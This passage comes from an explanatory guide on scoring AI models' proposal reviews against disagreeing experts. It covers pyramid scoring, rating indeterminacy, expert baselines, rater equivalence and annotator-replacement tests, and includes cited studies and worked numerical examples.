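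Majority votes can also put two models in the wrong order. Suppose 95% of experts agree about four proposals and 55% agree about six others. Model X sides with the majority on the four clear cases and with the minority on the six close ones, while Model Y does the opposite:

| | Agreement with the majority vote | Average agreement with individual experts |
|---|---|---|
| **Model X** | 0.40 | 0.65 |
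| **Model Y** | 0.60 | 0.35 |

Model Y scores highest when models are scored against the majority vote of a large panel, even though on all four clear cases it gives the answer that almost every expert rejects.

The proof that averaging is unbiased is short because Resnick and colleagues define a model's value as its expected score against a randomly chosen person. That definition suits an applicant who will face one unknown reviewer, but not a funder who wants a model to predict the decisions of a panel that votes by majority. For that funder, it makes more sense to score the model against the outcome of the vote, since a proposal that passes by six votes to four receives the same money as one that passes unanimously.

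The argument is about labels, but it extends fairly naturally to lists of points. Resnick and colleagues note that precision and recall are defined only for collections of items. A review is a collection of points, so an evaluator can calculate F1 for each proposal and each expert, then average the scores. In the example, this gives the 0.52 in the first row of the table of rules.

Averaging experts' answers is reasonable only if the people consulted represent the group the evaluator cares about and each answer is a valid judgement. A complaint about a table that doesn't exist is not a valid judgement, so it makes sense to look for such mistakes before averaging.

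### When there is a truth but nobody knows it

Resnick and colleagues also consider cases where a true answer exists but nobody can look it up, and every mistake is equally bad. They prove that in these cases no finite panel is sure to give a model the score it would get against the truth. Any panel of fallible people will sometimes vote for the wrong answer, and a perfect model will then lose marks for giving the right one.

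Scoring a model against raters who make mistakes can greatly understate its accuracy. In one simulated case, a model was right 99% of the time, while raters were right on 80% of the positive items and 70% of the negative ones. The model agreed with a single rater only 74% of the time. It agreed with the majority of five raters 88% of the time, which was still far below its true accuracy.

Bigger panels do not always rank models more accurately. In another constructed case, the better of two models was right 74% of the time and the other 64%. Scoring against single raters ranked the better model first, by 61.5% to 61.4%, but scoring against the majority vote of three raters ranked it second, by 63.1% to 63.3%. Because these margins are tiny, the example gives reason to doubt that a bigger panel guarantees the right order, but not to expect frequent reversals.

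Correcting the score mathematically would require knowing whether the model and the raters make the same mistakes. If the raters are right on 90% of items, a perfect model would agree with them 90% of the time. A model that is right on only 80% of items would also agree with them 90% of the time if it repeated all their mistakes and made its own on another 10% of items.

Resnick and colleagues think this combination is uncommon, because a truth that nobody can observe is usually subjective. It may be more common in expert reviews than they suggest. A proposed study either is or isn't large enough to detect the effect being tested, but nobody will find out which if the funder rejects the proposal. If the funder accepts it and the study is too small, the money is wasted regardless of how many reviewers would have noticed the problem. An evaluator in this position can report only agreement,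 as with the FDA's fallible tests.

### Weighting points by how many experts made them

Averaging over experts already gives more credit for widely shared points. In the example, the model's seven matches are three for point 1, which all the experts made, and two each for points 2 and 5. Nenkova and Passonneau made this kind of weighting explicit in 2004 with the *pyramid method*, designed to score summaries of news articles. They saw that people summarize the same articles differently, and that many of the summaries seem equally good.

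In this method, annotators divide several people's summaries into units of meaning, each no longer than a clause, and weight each unit by the number of summaries that contain it. For example, four summaries about the Lockerbie bombing all stated that two Libyans had been officially accused, so that unit had a weight of 4. Three dated the indictment to 1991, so the date had a weight of 3. Few units appear in every summary and many appear in only one, which gives the pyramid its shape.

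The score compares the total weight of a new summary's units with the highest total that a summary with the same number of units could reach:

$$P = \frac{\text{total weight of the units in the summary}}{\text{highest possible total for that number of units}}$$

The three experts' points form a pyramid, with point 1 at the top (weight 3), points 2, 3 and 5 in the middle (weight 2), and points 4, 6 and 7 at the bottom (weight 1). The model's five points have weights of 3, 2, 2, 0 and 0, which total 7. The highest possible total for five points is 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 10, so the model scores 0.70.

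No list of points could have an average F1 above 0.75 against these three experts, because a list that agrees more with one expert agrees less with another. A pyramid score can always reach 1, because it compares the model's list with the best list available.

*The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, 2007) describes this score as similar to precision, because it falls when a summary includes a minor unit in place of a major one. The paper also defines a version similar to recall, which divides the summary's total by the highest possible total for a list of *average* human length. The experts made four points each, so the highest possible total is 9 and the model scores 7/9, or 0.78. In a 2005 evaluation of summarising systems, this version distinguished better between systems and agreed more closely with other human ratings.

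It could work badly for long reviews, though. A model that made all seven of the experts' points would score 12/9, or 1.33, however much padding it added. Nenkova and colleagues note that scores above 1 are possible but never occurred in their data. Their summaries had a word limit, but language models' reviews often don't.

The pyramid method also shows how risky it is to rely on one expert. Nenkova and Passonneau collected ten summaries for each of three sets of articles and compared the scores from small pyramids with those from pyramids of nine summaries:

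| Summaries in the pyramid | Chance of misjudging which of two summaries is better, or whether they are equal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 35% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 18% |
| 4 | 14% |
| 5 | 10% |

When a new summary was scored against a single reference summary, its score could vary by as much as 0.5 depending on who wrote the reference. Even three references were sometimes too few. One summary scored 0.76 against the first three references but 0.52 against all nine, because it left out four facts that were common across the nine. Nenkova and Passonneau recommend four or five references. Scoring proposal reviews may require more, since reviewers can disagree about what is wrong with a proposal as well as about what to mention.

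Nenkova and colleagues say that the weights assume the people writing the summaries are equally capable. This is doubtful for a panel of specialists. If only the statistician notices that the analysis cannot answer the research question, this fatal flaw gets a weight of 1, while "the methods need more detail" may get 3. A word limit also makes people choose what matters most, so if they leave a fact out of a summary, that is some evidence that it is minor. Leaving a point out of a review with no word limit is weaker evidence, because the reviewer may not have noticed it. Evaluators could instead ask the experts to rate how serious every point on the combined list is and use those ratings as weights.

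### When one expert would accept several answers

An expert who rejects a borderline proposal may think that funding it would also be reasonable, but all the rules so far treat her answer as the only one she would accept. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) use *rating indeterminacy* to describe cases where an expert would accept more than one answer, and show that it can mislead people choosing an LLM judge.

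Most rating tasks use *forced choice*, in which each person has to select one option. The alternative is a *response set*, in which each person selects every option she considers reasonable. Forced choice can hide large differences. Suppose ten experts judge two proposals, and those who would accept either verdict choose "reject" when they have to pick one:

| | Accept only "reject" | Accept only "fund" | Accept either | Forced choice |
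|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Proposal 1** | 7 | 3 | 0 | 7 reject, 3 fund |
| **Proposal 2** | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 reject, 3 fund |

The experts' forced choices are the same for both proposals. If a model answers "fund", it seems to disagree with seven of the ten experts each time, but eight of the ten would accept that answer for Proposal 2.

LLM judges may settle such cases differently from people. One judge may agree with the experts about which answers are reasonable but look unreliable because it picks "fund" when it has to choose. Another may have quite different standards but happen to pick the same option as the experts.

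Guerdan and colleagues tested this with nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. They used standard forced-choice measures to select the best judge for each task, then checked how well that judge did at two practical jobs, deciding which outputs to block and estimating how many outputs had some property, such as being toxic. The selected judges performed as much as 31% worse than those selected with response sets. An earlier version of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), found a gap of 34% with five models and one set of online comments. Both figures are worst cases, and on some tasks the standard measures selected the best judge.

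In a task about the fluency of summaries, GPT-3.5 Turbo was the judge ranked best by one common measure, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 0.28 to the error in that estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1. The judges also differed greatly in how they handled doubtful cases. When a judge had picked the negative rating, the estimated chance that it would also have accepted the positive one ranged from 10% to 53% across judges.

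The main weakness of the evidence is that the datasets contained only people's forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to simulate the response sets people would have given, using the range they observed in the models. The results show that forced choice can be seriously misleading if people and models settle doubtful cases differently, but not how differently real experts settle them.

The remedies take fairly little effort. An evaluator can add a "maybe" option and tell raters exactly when to use it, or collect response sets. An evaluator who already has forced-choice ratings can collect both forced-choice and response-set ratings for about 100 items and use them to adjust the rest. In the simulations, this worked almost as well as having response sets for every item.

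The method needs a fixed list of options, so it doesn't apply directly to free text. But an evaluator can get similar information by asking experts which of their colleagues' points they would also accept. If Expert A read point 5 and agreed with it, the evaluator could count it as acceptable to her without requiring the model to mention it. The model's precision against her would rise from 0.40 to 0.60, and its recall would stay at 0.50.

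### Matching the whole range of opinion

Another possibility is to compare the model with the full distribution of experts' answers instead of choosing a reference answer. Suppose 60% of experts would reject a proposal, 30% would ask for revisions and 10% would fund it. A model matches this distribution if it gives the three verdicts in the same proportions when asked repeatedly.

Matching the distribution of expert verdicts conflicts with agreeing with as many experts as possible. If 60% of experts choose "reject" and the other two verdicts get 30% and 10%, a model that always answers "reject" agrees with a random expert 60% of the time. A model that gives each verdict as often as the experts do agrees only 46% of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2$), because it sometimes gives a less common verdict when the expert chose "reject". "Reject" is the better answer for a single recommendation,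 but the distribution is better for showing an applicant how reviewers are likely to react.

The conflict disappears if the model states a probability for each verdict instead of choosing one. The evaluator can then score it against each expert using the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that expert's verdict, where lower is better. A model that states the experts' actual split of 60%, 30% and 10% averages 0.90, the best possible average. A model that states 90%, 5% and 5% averages 1.26. This score lets the evaluator follow Resnick and colleagues' advice while also rewarding the model for describing the whole range of opinion.

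Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested whether 32 models reproduce the range of human answers to questions about what follows from short texts. For each question, they compared the share of people who chose each answer with the share of models that did. Scoring against a single correct label would have been too crude, because an answer chosen by 30% of people and one chosen by 10% would both count as wrong.

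To make the errors easier to interpret, they calculated how many randomly chosen people would reproduce the distribution equally well. If the true shares are $h_1, h_2, \dots$, the shares among $m$ random people have an expected squared error of:

$$\frac{1 - \sum_l h_l^2}{m}$$

If people's answers split 60%, 30% and 10%, the error is 0.54 for one person and 0.18 for three, so a group of models with an error of 0.18 would be equivalent to three people. On the three sets of questions, the 32 models were equivalent to 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people. Li and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to only 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7 people, because the models tend to make the same errors. These were not expert judgements, but the result suggests that adding more models is a poor way to fill gaps in an expert panel.

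Matching distributions also takes far more experts than the other methods. If one out of three experts raises a point, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all experts who would raise it runs from about 1% to 91%, so a panel of three gives almost no evidence of whether a model raises the point too often or too rarely. An evaluator who has only a few experts per proposal would do better to average the model's scores against each expert.

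### What averages hide about minority schools

Experts in many fields belong to schools with different standards. Suppose seven out of ten reviewers value controlled experiments most and the other three value long interviews. One model has an F1 of 0.70 against each of the seven and 0.10 against each of the three, while another has 0.52 against all ten. Both average 0.52, but the first is almost useless to anyone who does interview research.

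Merging the experts' lists can hide even more. If all three interview researchers make the same criticism and nobody else does, a reference that requires a majority omits it. In a pyramid, it has a weight of 3 out of a possible 10. The full distribution would show that 30% of the experts made it, but not whether the same 30% also made some other criticism. Three people who share a coherent view of good research can produce similar percentages to three who each have a separate quirk.

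The simplest remedy is to report a separate score for each school. Resnick and colleagues discuss similar proposals for groups whose judgements differ systematically. The evaluator should define the schools in advance, for example by the experts' training or methods. Experts' stated criteria are a less certain guide because they don't always match how the experts score. Sorting experts by their answers afterwards is risky because it will produce apparent schools even when the differences are random. Each school also needs several experts, or its score will mostly reflect one person's habits.

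An average also depends on which reviewers the evaluator invited. If the panel had five reviewers from each school, the first model's average F1 would fall from 0.52 to 0.40, while the second model's would stay at 0.52. Resnick and colleagues warn that scores are biased when the raters differ systematically from the population of interest. A funder can find out how many researchers in its field belong to each school, but it may still want to give a small school more weight than its size justifies, for instance to support a neglected method.

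## What score would show that a model agrees with experts as well as they agree with each other?

When experts disagree, a model's score should be compared with how well the experts agree with each other, not with a perfect score. In the invented example, the model's average F1 is 0.52, and the highest possible average is 0.75. Any two experts share two of the four points each listed, so one expert's list has an F1 of 0.50 against another's, slightly below the model's average.

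That 0.50 is the *expert baseline*, the score an expert gets when evaluated against other experts in the same way as the model. Without it, a reader can't tell whether the model scored 0.52 because it is bad at reviewing proposals or because people rarely agree about them.

A model can agree with experts more than they agree with each other, and so score above the baseline, just by sticking to common concerns. At least two experts made each of points 1, 2, 3 and 5, and a list of those four points would have an F1 of 0.75 against each expert.

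### The 65% result and its critics

Search engine researchers met this problem decades ago. They test a search engine by asking people to mark which documents are relevant to a topic, then calculating the engine's precision and recall. But people mark different documents. In the 1990s the US standards agency NIST, which runs the TREC search evaluations, had two extra assessors judge some of the same documents for 49 topics. The standard analysis, *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000), reports that one assessor measured against another had a precision and a recall of about 65%. At that level, two assessors agree on fewer than half of the documents that either marks (a Jaccard score of 0.48).

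Voorhees called this a "practical upper bound on retrieval performance", because people agree with each other no better than that. Cormack and Grossman disputed this in *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall* (2017). They treat each judgement as fallible evidence of whether a document is relevant. If two assessors both make mistakes, each will usually score lower against the other than against the truth, so a method that makes fewer mistakes than either could exceed 65%.

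A simulation tested the idea using the stored TREC judgements. Software learned which documents to show next from the judgements of one of the two extra assessors. In one version, the other extra assessor ruled on documents where the software and the first assessor disagreed. The official assessor's judgements were the standard for comparison.

| Method | Documents read | Recall | Precision | F1 |
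|---|---|---|---|---|
| One assessor reads everything | 567,528 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| One assessor with the software | 22,911 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| One assessor with the software, and a second to settle disagreements | 23,662 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.69 |

The method with two assessors beats a single assessor on both measures with 4% of the reading, so it is possible to score higher than the level of agreement between two individuals. However, a single assessor has about the same F1 with or without the software, and F1 improves only when a second person joins. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a team can exceed the human level than that software alone can.

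Cormack and Grossman also measured how well an expert agrees with himself. Roger Christman, a state archivist, had sorted 401,960 emails from the office of a former governor of Virginia. More than two years later, he judged a sample of 2,798 again without seeing his earlier decisions. On three questions, such as whether an email belonged in the archive, the overlap between his two reviews was 81%, 60% and 64%. The software, which was trained on his first review, made choices that overlapped with his second by 80%, 62% and 56%. On the first two questions, its choices matched his second review about as well as his own earlier decisions did.

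Errors in a reference can distort a score far more than these figures suggest. In a 2009 TREC task on legal documents, the best systems' estimated recall on four topics rose from under 20% to about 80% after an expert ruled on disagreements between the systems and the first assessors. Cormack and Grossman explain that the assessors' sample represented over 700,000 irrelevant documents. Wrongly marking even a small share of these as relevant adds thousands of documents that no good system would find, which lowers estimated recall. Critics objected that the expert's rulings favoured the systems. The FDA's warning about rechecking only the disagreements also applies, so true recall may be somewhat below 80%.

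All of this assumes that a document either is or isn't relevant. Many points in a proposal review have no such right or wrong answer. A model may exceed the expert baseline on those by keeping to the points that most experts make, rather than by making fewer mistakes.

### A human bound of 0.81

In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (2025), Parry, Fröbe and colleagues repeated the NIST exercise on a newer and heavily used search test from 2019. The test has 43 queries, and assessors grade each passage from 0 (not relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). Eight academics did the new grading, two for each query. The queries are short and come without explanation. "Dog day afternoon meaning", for example, could be about a phrase or the film of that name.

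Agreement between the original and the new assessors was low. Kappa was 0.11 to 0.19 with all four grades, and about 0.3 when the researchers reduced the grades to two, relevant and not relevant.

The usual measure for this test is *nDCG@10*, which rewards a search engine for putting the best passages near the top of its first ten results. In a common version, each result earns its grade divided by a number that grows with its position:

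$$\text{DCG@10} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)} \qquad \text{nDCG@10} = \frac{\text{DCG@10}}{\text{highest possible DCG@10}}$$

Here $g_i$ is the grade of the result in position $i$. If there were only three passages and an engine listed them with grades in the order 3, 0, 2, its DCG would be 3 + 0 + 1 = 4. The best order (3, 2, 0) gives 4.26, so the engine's nDCG is 0.94.

Parry and colleagues then treated the new assessors as if they were a search engine. They ranked the passages by the average of the two new grades and scored this ranking against the original assessors' grades. It scored 0.81, while the best systems scored between 0.78 and 0.80. Those systems were therefore already about level with people, even though the scale ends at 1.0 and seems to leave them plenty of room to improve.

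The 0.81 comes from averaging two people's grades, so it is not one person's score. When the researchers used the lower of the two grades instead, the score was 0.76. "Human level" therefore depends on how many people grade and how the researchers combine their grades.

Parry and colleagues suspect that a system scoring above 0.81 might have learned the original assessors' opinions instead of getting better at search. Cormack and Grossman's explanation is that a system exceeds the human level because it makes fewer mistakes. The score doesn't show which explanation is true of a given system. Scoring the system against new experts would help, because a system that had only learned the original assessors' opinions should lose its lead.

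Comparisons between systems were much more stable than the judgements behind them. Kendall's tau between the systems' original ranking and their ranking under the new grades was 0.88, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. About 94% of pairs of systems therefore kept their order, assuming no ties. Voorhees also found very high correlations. Disagreement among assessors can lower every system's score but still seldom change which of two systems does better.

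This helps anyone who only wants to choose between two models. But the systems whose rank changed most were built on large language models or trained on their output, and some that used GPT-4o fell significantly. An evaluator comparing language models should therefore check whether the ranking stays the same with different experts.

### A fair comparison on the invented example

An expert's score is a useful baseline only if the model is scored against the same kind of reference. This is easy when the reference is a single expert. When the reference is pooled, the evaluator leaves out one of the three experts, pools the points of the other two, and scores both the left-out expert and the model against that pool. She repeats this for each expert and averages the results.

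| Reference | | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One other expert** | Expert | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| | Model | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| **Every point made by either of two experts** | Left-out expert | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| | Model | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The model scores slightly higher than the experts when the references are separate and slightly lower when they are pooled. Suppose Expert A is the one left out. When B and C are separate references, a point they both made counts twice, so the model gets double credit for points 1 and 5, while Expert A gets it only for point 1. When B and C are pooled, each point counts once. The model and Expert A then each cover three of the six points, so their recall is equal, but the model's precision is lower because two of its five points are unmatched, compared with one of Expert A's four.

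Both comparisons are fair. The model is about as good as a colleague at anticipating what one expert will say, but more likely than a colleague to raise something that neither of two experts would. (With a single proposal, differences this small could easily be luck. A real study would need many proposals and a margin of error.)

The pools must also draw on the same number of experts. If the evaluator scored the model against all three experts but each expert against only the other two, the model's pool would have seven points instead of six. The model's recall would drop to 0.43 and seem worse than the experts' 0.50, though its review hadn't changed. Adding experts to the pool can also raise the model's precision but never lower it. The worst mistake is to leave an expert's own points in the pool she is scored against, because her precision is then 1.00 whatever she wrote.

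Majority votes create the same problem. Suppose that for every proposal, 80% of experts would give one verdict and 20% the other. Two experts agree 68% of the time ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$), but an expert agrees with the majority vote of a large panel 80% of the time. A model no better than a typical expert would therefore score 80% against the vote and appear to beat the experts' 68%. Resnick and colleagues warn against this comparison and insist on scoring the model and the people against the same panel.

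### Rater equivalence

A baseline of one expert may also be the wrong comparison for a funder that uses three reviewers per proposal. Resnick and colleagues propose measuring how many people a model is worth, which they call its *rater equivalence*. The calculation has five steps:

1. For each proposal, set one expert's answer aside as the reference.
2. Form a panel from the remaining experts and combine their answers into one, for instance by majority vote.
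3. Score the panel's answer against the reference. Repeat this with many different splits of the experts and average the scores.
4. Do the same for panels of one, two, three and more experts, and plot the average score against the size of the panel. The result is the *power curve*.
5. Score the model against the same references. Its rater equivalence is the panel size at which the power curve reaches the model's score.

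For the proposals on which experts split 80% to 20%, the power curve looks like this:

| Experts on the panel | Agreement with one other expert |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 68% |
| 3 | 74% |
| 5 | 77% |
| Unlimited | 80% |

A panel of two experts does no better than one expert because it has to break ties at random. A model that agrees with a randomly chosen expert 72% of the time has a rater equivalence of about 2.7, meaning that it does as well as using three experts on 70% of the proposals and two on the rest. No one could score above 80%, so 72% is better than it may sound.

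Combining the panel's answers badly makes the model look better than it should. Resnick and colleagues studied whether votes on Reddit predict which of two images people prefer. When they used the panel's raw vote shares as its prediction, Reddit's votes predicted as well as a panel of 11.4 people. Raw shares are a poor prediction because a panel of one always gives one image 100%. They then used the other items to estimate how often each pattern of votes is followed by another vote of the same kind. With this better method of combining answers, Reddit's votes predicted only as well as a panel of 2.4 people.

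They also reanalysed a program that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. Its score equalled that of a group of 4.2 people, or 7.6 after they adjusted its probabilities to match how often people saw an attack. The second figure has a wide margin of error because the power curve is nearly flat beyond a few people, so a tiny change in the score greatly changes the equivalent number of people.

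The idea can also be applied to lists of points, but these need their own rule for combining a panel's answers. In the invented example, one expert scores 0.50 against another. If a panel of two submits every point that either expert made, it scores 0.60 against the third, and the model's 0.52 is equivalent to about 1.2 experts. If the panel submits only the points that both made, it scores 0.33, which is worse than one expert alone. The model would then appear to beat any panel in the example, but only because the rule combines the experts' lists badly.

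In practice, the number of experts limits how far the curve can extend. With three experts per proposal, one has to serve as the reference, so the curve stops at two experts.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

Rater equivalence gives a number, and someone still has to decide whether it is high enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a procedure that ends in a yes or a no. It tests whether using the model is as good as recruiting one more person, and needs at least three people who have judged the same 50 to 100 items. The steps are as follows:

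1. Leave out one expert.
2. For each item, measure how well the model agrees with the remaining experts, and how well the left-out expert does. For labels, this is the share of the remaining experts who gave the same label. For free text, it can be the average similarity to their answers.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the left-out expert ($\rho^f$), and the share on which she does at least as well as the model ($\rho^h$). A tie counts towards both.
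4. Use a t-test to check whether $\rho^f$ is significantly greater than $\rho^h - \varepsilon$. The margin $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the model being cheaper.
5. Repeat for every expert, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

F1 can measure the similarity between lists of points. When Expert A is left out of the invented example, the model's average F1 against B and C is 0.56 and hers is 0.50, so the model agrees with them more than she does. The result is the same when Expert C is left out. When Expert B is left out, B scores higher than the model, with 0.50 to its 0.44. A real test would repeat this comparison for each proposal.

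The margin is generous. Calderon and colleagues suggest an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs the most. Suppose that, out of 100 proposals, the model agrees better with the other experts on 25, the left-out expert does so on 30, and they tie on 45. Ties count for both, so $\rho^f$ is 0.70 and $\rho^h$ is 0.75. With a margin of 0.2, the model has to beat 0.55, and before the correction it does so by a statistically significant amount. By this test it can replace her, even though she did better on more proposals. That may be sensible for sorting routine applications, but a funder could reasonably want a smaller margin for final decisions.

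Many of the results depend on the choice of margin. Calderon and colleagues tried a range of margins with four models on ten datasets. The models passed on nearly every dataset with margins above 0.3 and failed on nearly every one with margins below 0.05. With the suggested margins, at least one of the six models in the main experiments passed on nine of the ten datasets under some form of prompt. The models date from 2024, so the pass rates are less interesting than how much they varied within a task. On images of skin lesions, for example, all the models that could process images passed on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape.

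Like F1, the test can reward a model for giving the most common label. In one dataset, people gave 89% of summaries the top score for consistency. Mistral, the model that did best there, also gave top scores to nearly everything. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's for the dataset as a whole. Calderon and colleagues suggest reweighting the items when one label dominates.

### AltRA-Test

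The Alternative Annotator Test compares the model with particular people, each of whom has to judge enough of the items. Funders rarely have such data, because they send different proposals to different reviewers. In November 2026, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, introduced a version without this requirement. (They include all three inventors of the older test.) It needs at least three human judgements per item, but it doesn't matter who made them:

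1. Draw a random sample of items, as many as there are in the dataset, allowing repeats.
2. For each item drawn, pick three of its human judgements at random.
3. Make a copy of these panels in which the model's judgement replaces one of the three.
4. Calculate the agreement within the human panels ($R_h$) and within the mixed panels ($R_m$), normally with Krippendorff's alpha.
5. Check whether $R_m$ is above $R_h$ minus a margin.
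6. Repeat all of this several hundred times. The model passes if it clears the check in at least 95% of the repetitions.

The margin depends on how much people disagree:

$$\varepsilon = 0.1 \times (1 - R_h)$$

If the human panels have an alpha of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40 and the margin is 0.04, so the mixed panels need an alpha above 0.56. This margin allows disagreement to rise by up to 10% when the model replaces a person. Only two of the three pairs in a mixed panel include the model, so the model can disagree with people roughly 15% more than they disagree with each other and still pass. The margin is smaller for panels of more than three, because replacing one person out of ten changes the panel's disagreement less than replacing one out of three.

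Omar and colleagues used simulations in which they knew the right answers to choose the value 0.1. With 200 items, 98% of the simulated models that were more accurate than the simulated people passed the test, as did fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. With 100 items, 88% of the more accurate models passed.

They then tested 18 models on 20 real datasets covering text, images, audio and video. Some models couldn't handle every format, which left 201 pairs of a model and a dataset. The model passed in 71 of these (35%) when the prompt told it to reason step by step, and in 95 (47%) when they counted each model's best result from up to five kinds of prompt. The higher figure is slightly inflated, because more attempts give a model more chances to pass by luck. Evaluators who want to use the best prompt should choose it on separate items. Among models that passed with 300 items,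 the median number needed to pass was 111, so about 100 items are often enough.

Whether a model passed depended more on the task than on the model. All the text models passed when judging the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed when judging persuasiveness. On a dataset about loneliness, people agreed with an alpha of 0.90, but adding even the best model lowered it to 0.61.

The images in one dataset have known labels, so the test could be checked against the truth. People labelled the images correctly 94% of the time on average. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This strongly supports the test for questions with a right answer. Subjective judgements can't be checked this way, and none of the 20 datasets consists of proposal reviews. The test accepts any measure of agreement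 that corrects for chance, so an evaluator could apply it to lists of points with the version of alpha based on F1, but this would be a new use of the test.

### When a pass means little

When experts barely agree with each other, even a model that answers at random can pass the test. Suppose the human panels have an alpha of 0.06. With a random model on the mixed panels, only one pair of raters in three has any real agreement, so alpha falls to about 0.02. The loss of 0.04 is well within the margin of 0.094, so the model passes. In their simulations, Omar and colleagues found that random models began to pass when human alpha fell below 0.1, and they recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2.

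Proposal reviews may be close to that limit. At one of the Norwegian funders that Hesselberg and colleagues studied, differences between applications explained only 18% of the variance in scores, and alpha would be roughly the same size. A model that passed there would be about as unreliable as a reviewer, so passing would be little reason to use it.

The older test usually becomes harder to pass when experts disagree, because noise hides the difference between the model and the left-out expert. But it can become easier when there are many labels to choose from. If the experts rarely choose the same label, neither the model nor the left-out expert will match anyone on most items. These items count as ties, and with a margin of 0.2, enough ties will let the model pass. Calderon and colleagues advise researchers to always report how well the people agreed, and to use a smaller margin if they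 agreed poorly.

A model can also pass overall while agreeing poorly with one group of experts. Four models passed on a set of conversations that people had rated for safety, but when Omar and colleagues repeated the test within each of 13 demographic groups, only one model passed in all of them.

### Shared errors and better models

None of these methods can detect a mistake that the experts make too. Suppose everyone in a field uses a statistical test that doesn't suit their data, and a model has learned to review from their writing. Neither the experts nor the model will object to the test, so the model's precision and recall are unaffected. Cormack and Grossman think that scores near the top of the scale partly measure how well a method reproduces the flaws in its reference. A method can't reproduce random flaws, but it can reproduce systematic ones that it shares with the experts. Above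 a certain level, a higher score may therefore be a sign that the method shares more of the experts' flaws.

Omar and colleagues simulated people and models that tended towards the same wrong answers. Even then, models less accurate than the people passed less than 5% of the time. This is only partly reassuring, because each simulated person made mistakes independently, so at least one person was still right on most items. When a whole field makes the same mistake, it appears in every review.

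The opposite problem is that a model better than the experts has no way to show it. Imagine a yes-or-no question that does have a right answer. Three experts each get it right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent:

| | Right answers | Agreement with each expert |
|---|---|---|
| **One of the experts** | 80% | 68% |
| **Perfect model** | 100% | 80% |
| **Model that copies the experts' majority vote** | 90% | 84% |

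The perfect model scores above the expert baseline but below an imitator that is wrong one time in ten. Calderon and colleagues proved more generally that, in their test with labels, always giving the annotators' majority answer earns the highest possible score. Training a model to maximise agreement will therefore push it towards imitating the experts, even where they are wrong.

Adding more experts of the same kind would not reveal either problem. An evaluator can plant mistakes in some of the proposals and count how many the model and the experts each find, which gives at least those points a ground truth. The evaluator can also check at least a sample of the reviews against facts that emerge later, such as whether a funded study recruited enough participants.

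## Is a point that no expert raised an error?

In the invented example, the model's precision against all three experts' points is 0.60. The remaining 0.40 includes both point 8, the hallucination, and point 9, the sensible new objection, so it is not an error rate. The model's hallucination rate is one point in five, or 0.20.

Other models could have the same precision and a very different hallucination rate:

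| The model's five points | Precision | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three true matches, two good new objections | 0.60 | 0 |
| Three true matches, one good new objection, one invention | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Three true matches, two inventions | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Two true matches, one match that repeats an expert's factual mistake, two inventions | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The last row shows that 1 minus precision isn't even an upper limit on the hallucination rate, because matched points can be false too.

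An unmatched point can also be true but not worth making. It may show bad judgement, such as demanding a large sample from a small pilot study, or be trivial, such as noting a misplaced comma. Someone has to read the points to find out how common each kind is.

### Two committees, two sets of decisions

The best evidence comes from scientific peer review, where several experts routinely review the same paper and their decisions vary a lot. In 2014 and 2021, the machine learning conference NeurIPS had two committees independently review about 10% of its submissions. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted (49.5% in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021).

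The committees disagreed on 26% of papers in 2014 and 23% in 2021. If both accepted the same number, each accepted roughly a quarter. Committees that picked a quarter of the papers at random would have rejected about three quarters of each other's choices. The real committees agreed more often than that, with a kappa of about 0.3. A model that disagrees with one committee might well have agreed with the other.

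Verdicts don't show which criticisms the reviewers made, however. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, compared individual comments from GPT-4 with those of human reviewers, adjusting the comparison between humans for the number of comments:

| | GPT-4's comments that match one reviewer | Overlap between two reviewers | GPT-4's comments that match any reviewer |
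|---|---|---|---|
| **Nature-family journals (3,096 papers)** | 30.85% | 28.58% | 57.55% |
| **ICLR, a machine learning conference (1,709 papers)** | 39.23% | 35.25% | 77.18% |

GPT-4 is now an old model, but the results illustrate a lasting problem with unmatched points. On the journal papers, 69% of its comments matched nothing raised by a single reviewer, while 42% of the same comments matched nothing raised by any of the paper's reviewers. More reviewers would presumably have raised some of the points in that 42%.

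The matches were mostly specific to the paper being reviewed. When Liang and colleagues compared the human reviews with GPT-4's feedback on other papers from the same journal and category, the overlap fell from 30.85% to 0.43%. But on the ICLR papers, GPT-4 commented on the implications of the research about seven times as often as human reviewers did, and on novelty about a tenth as often. Some of its comments may have been unmatched simply because few reviewers write about implications. The overlap figures don't measure whether those comments were correct or useful.

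### What 45 scientists thought of the criticisms

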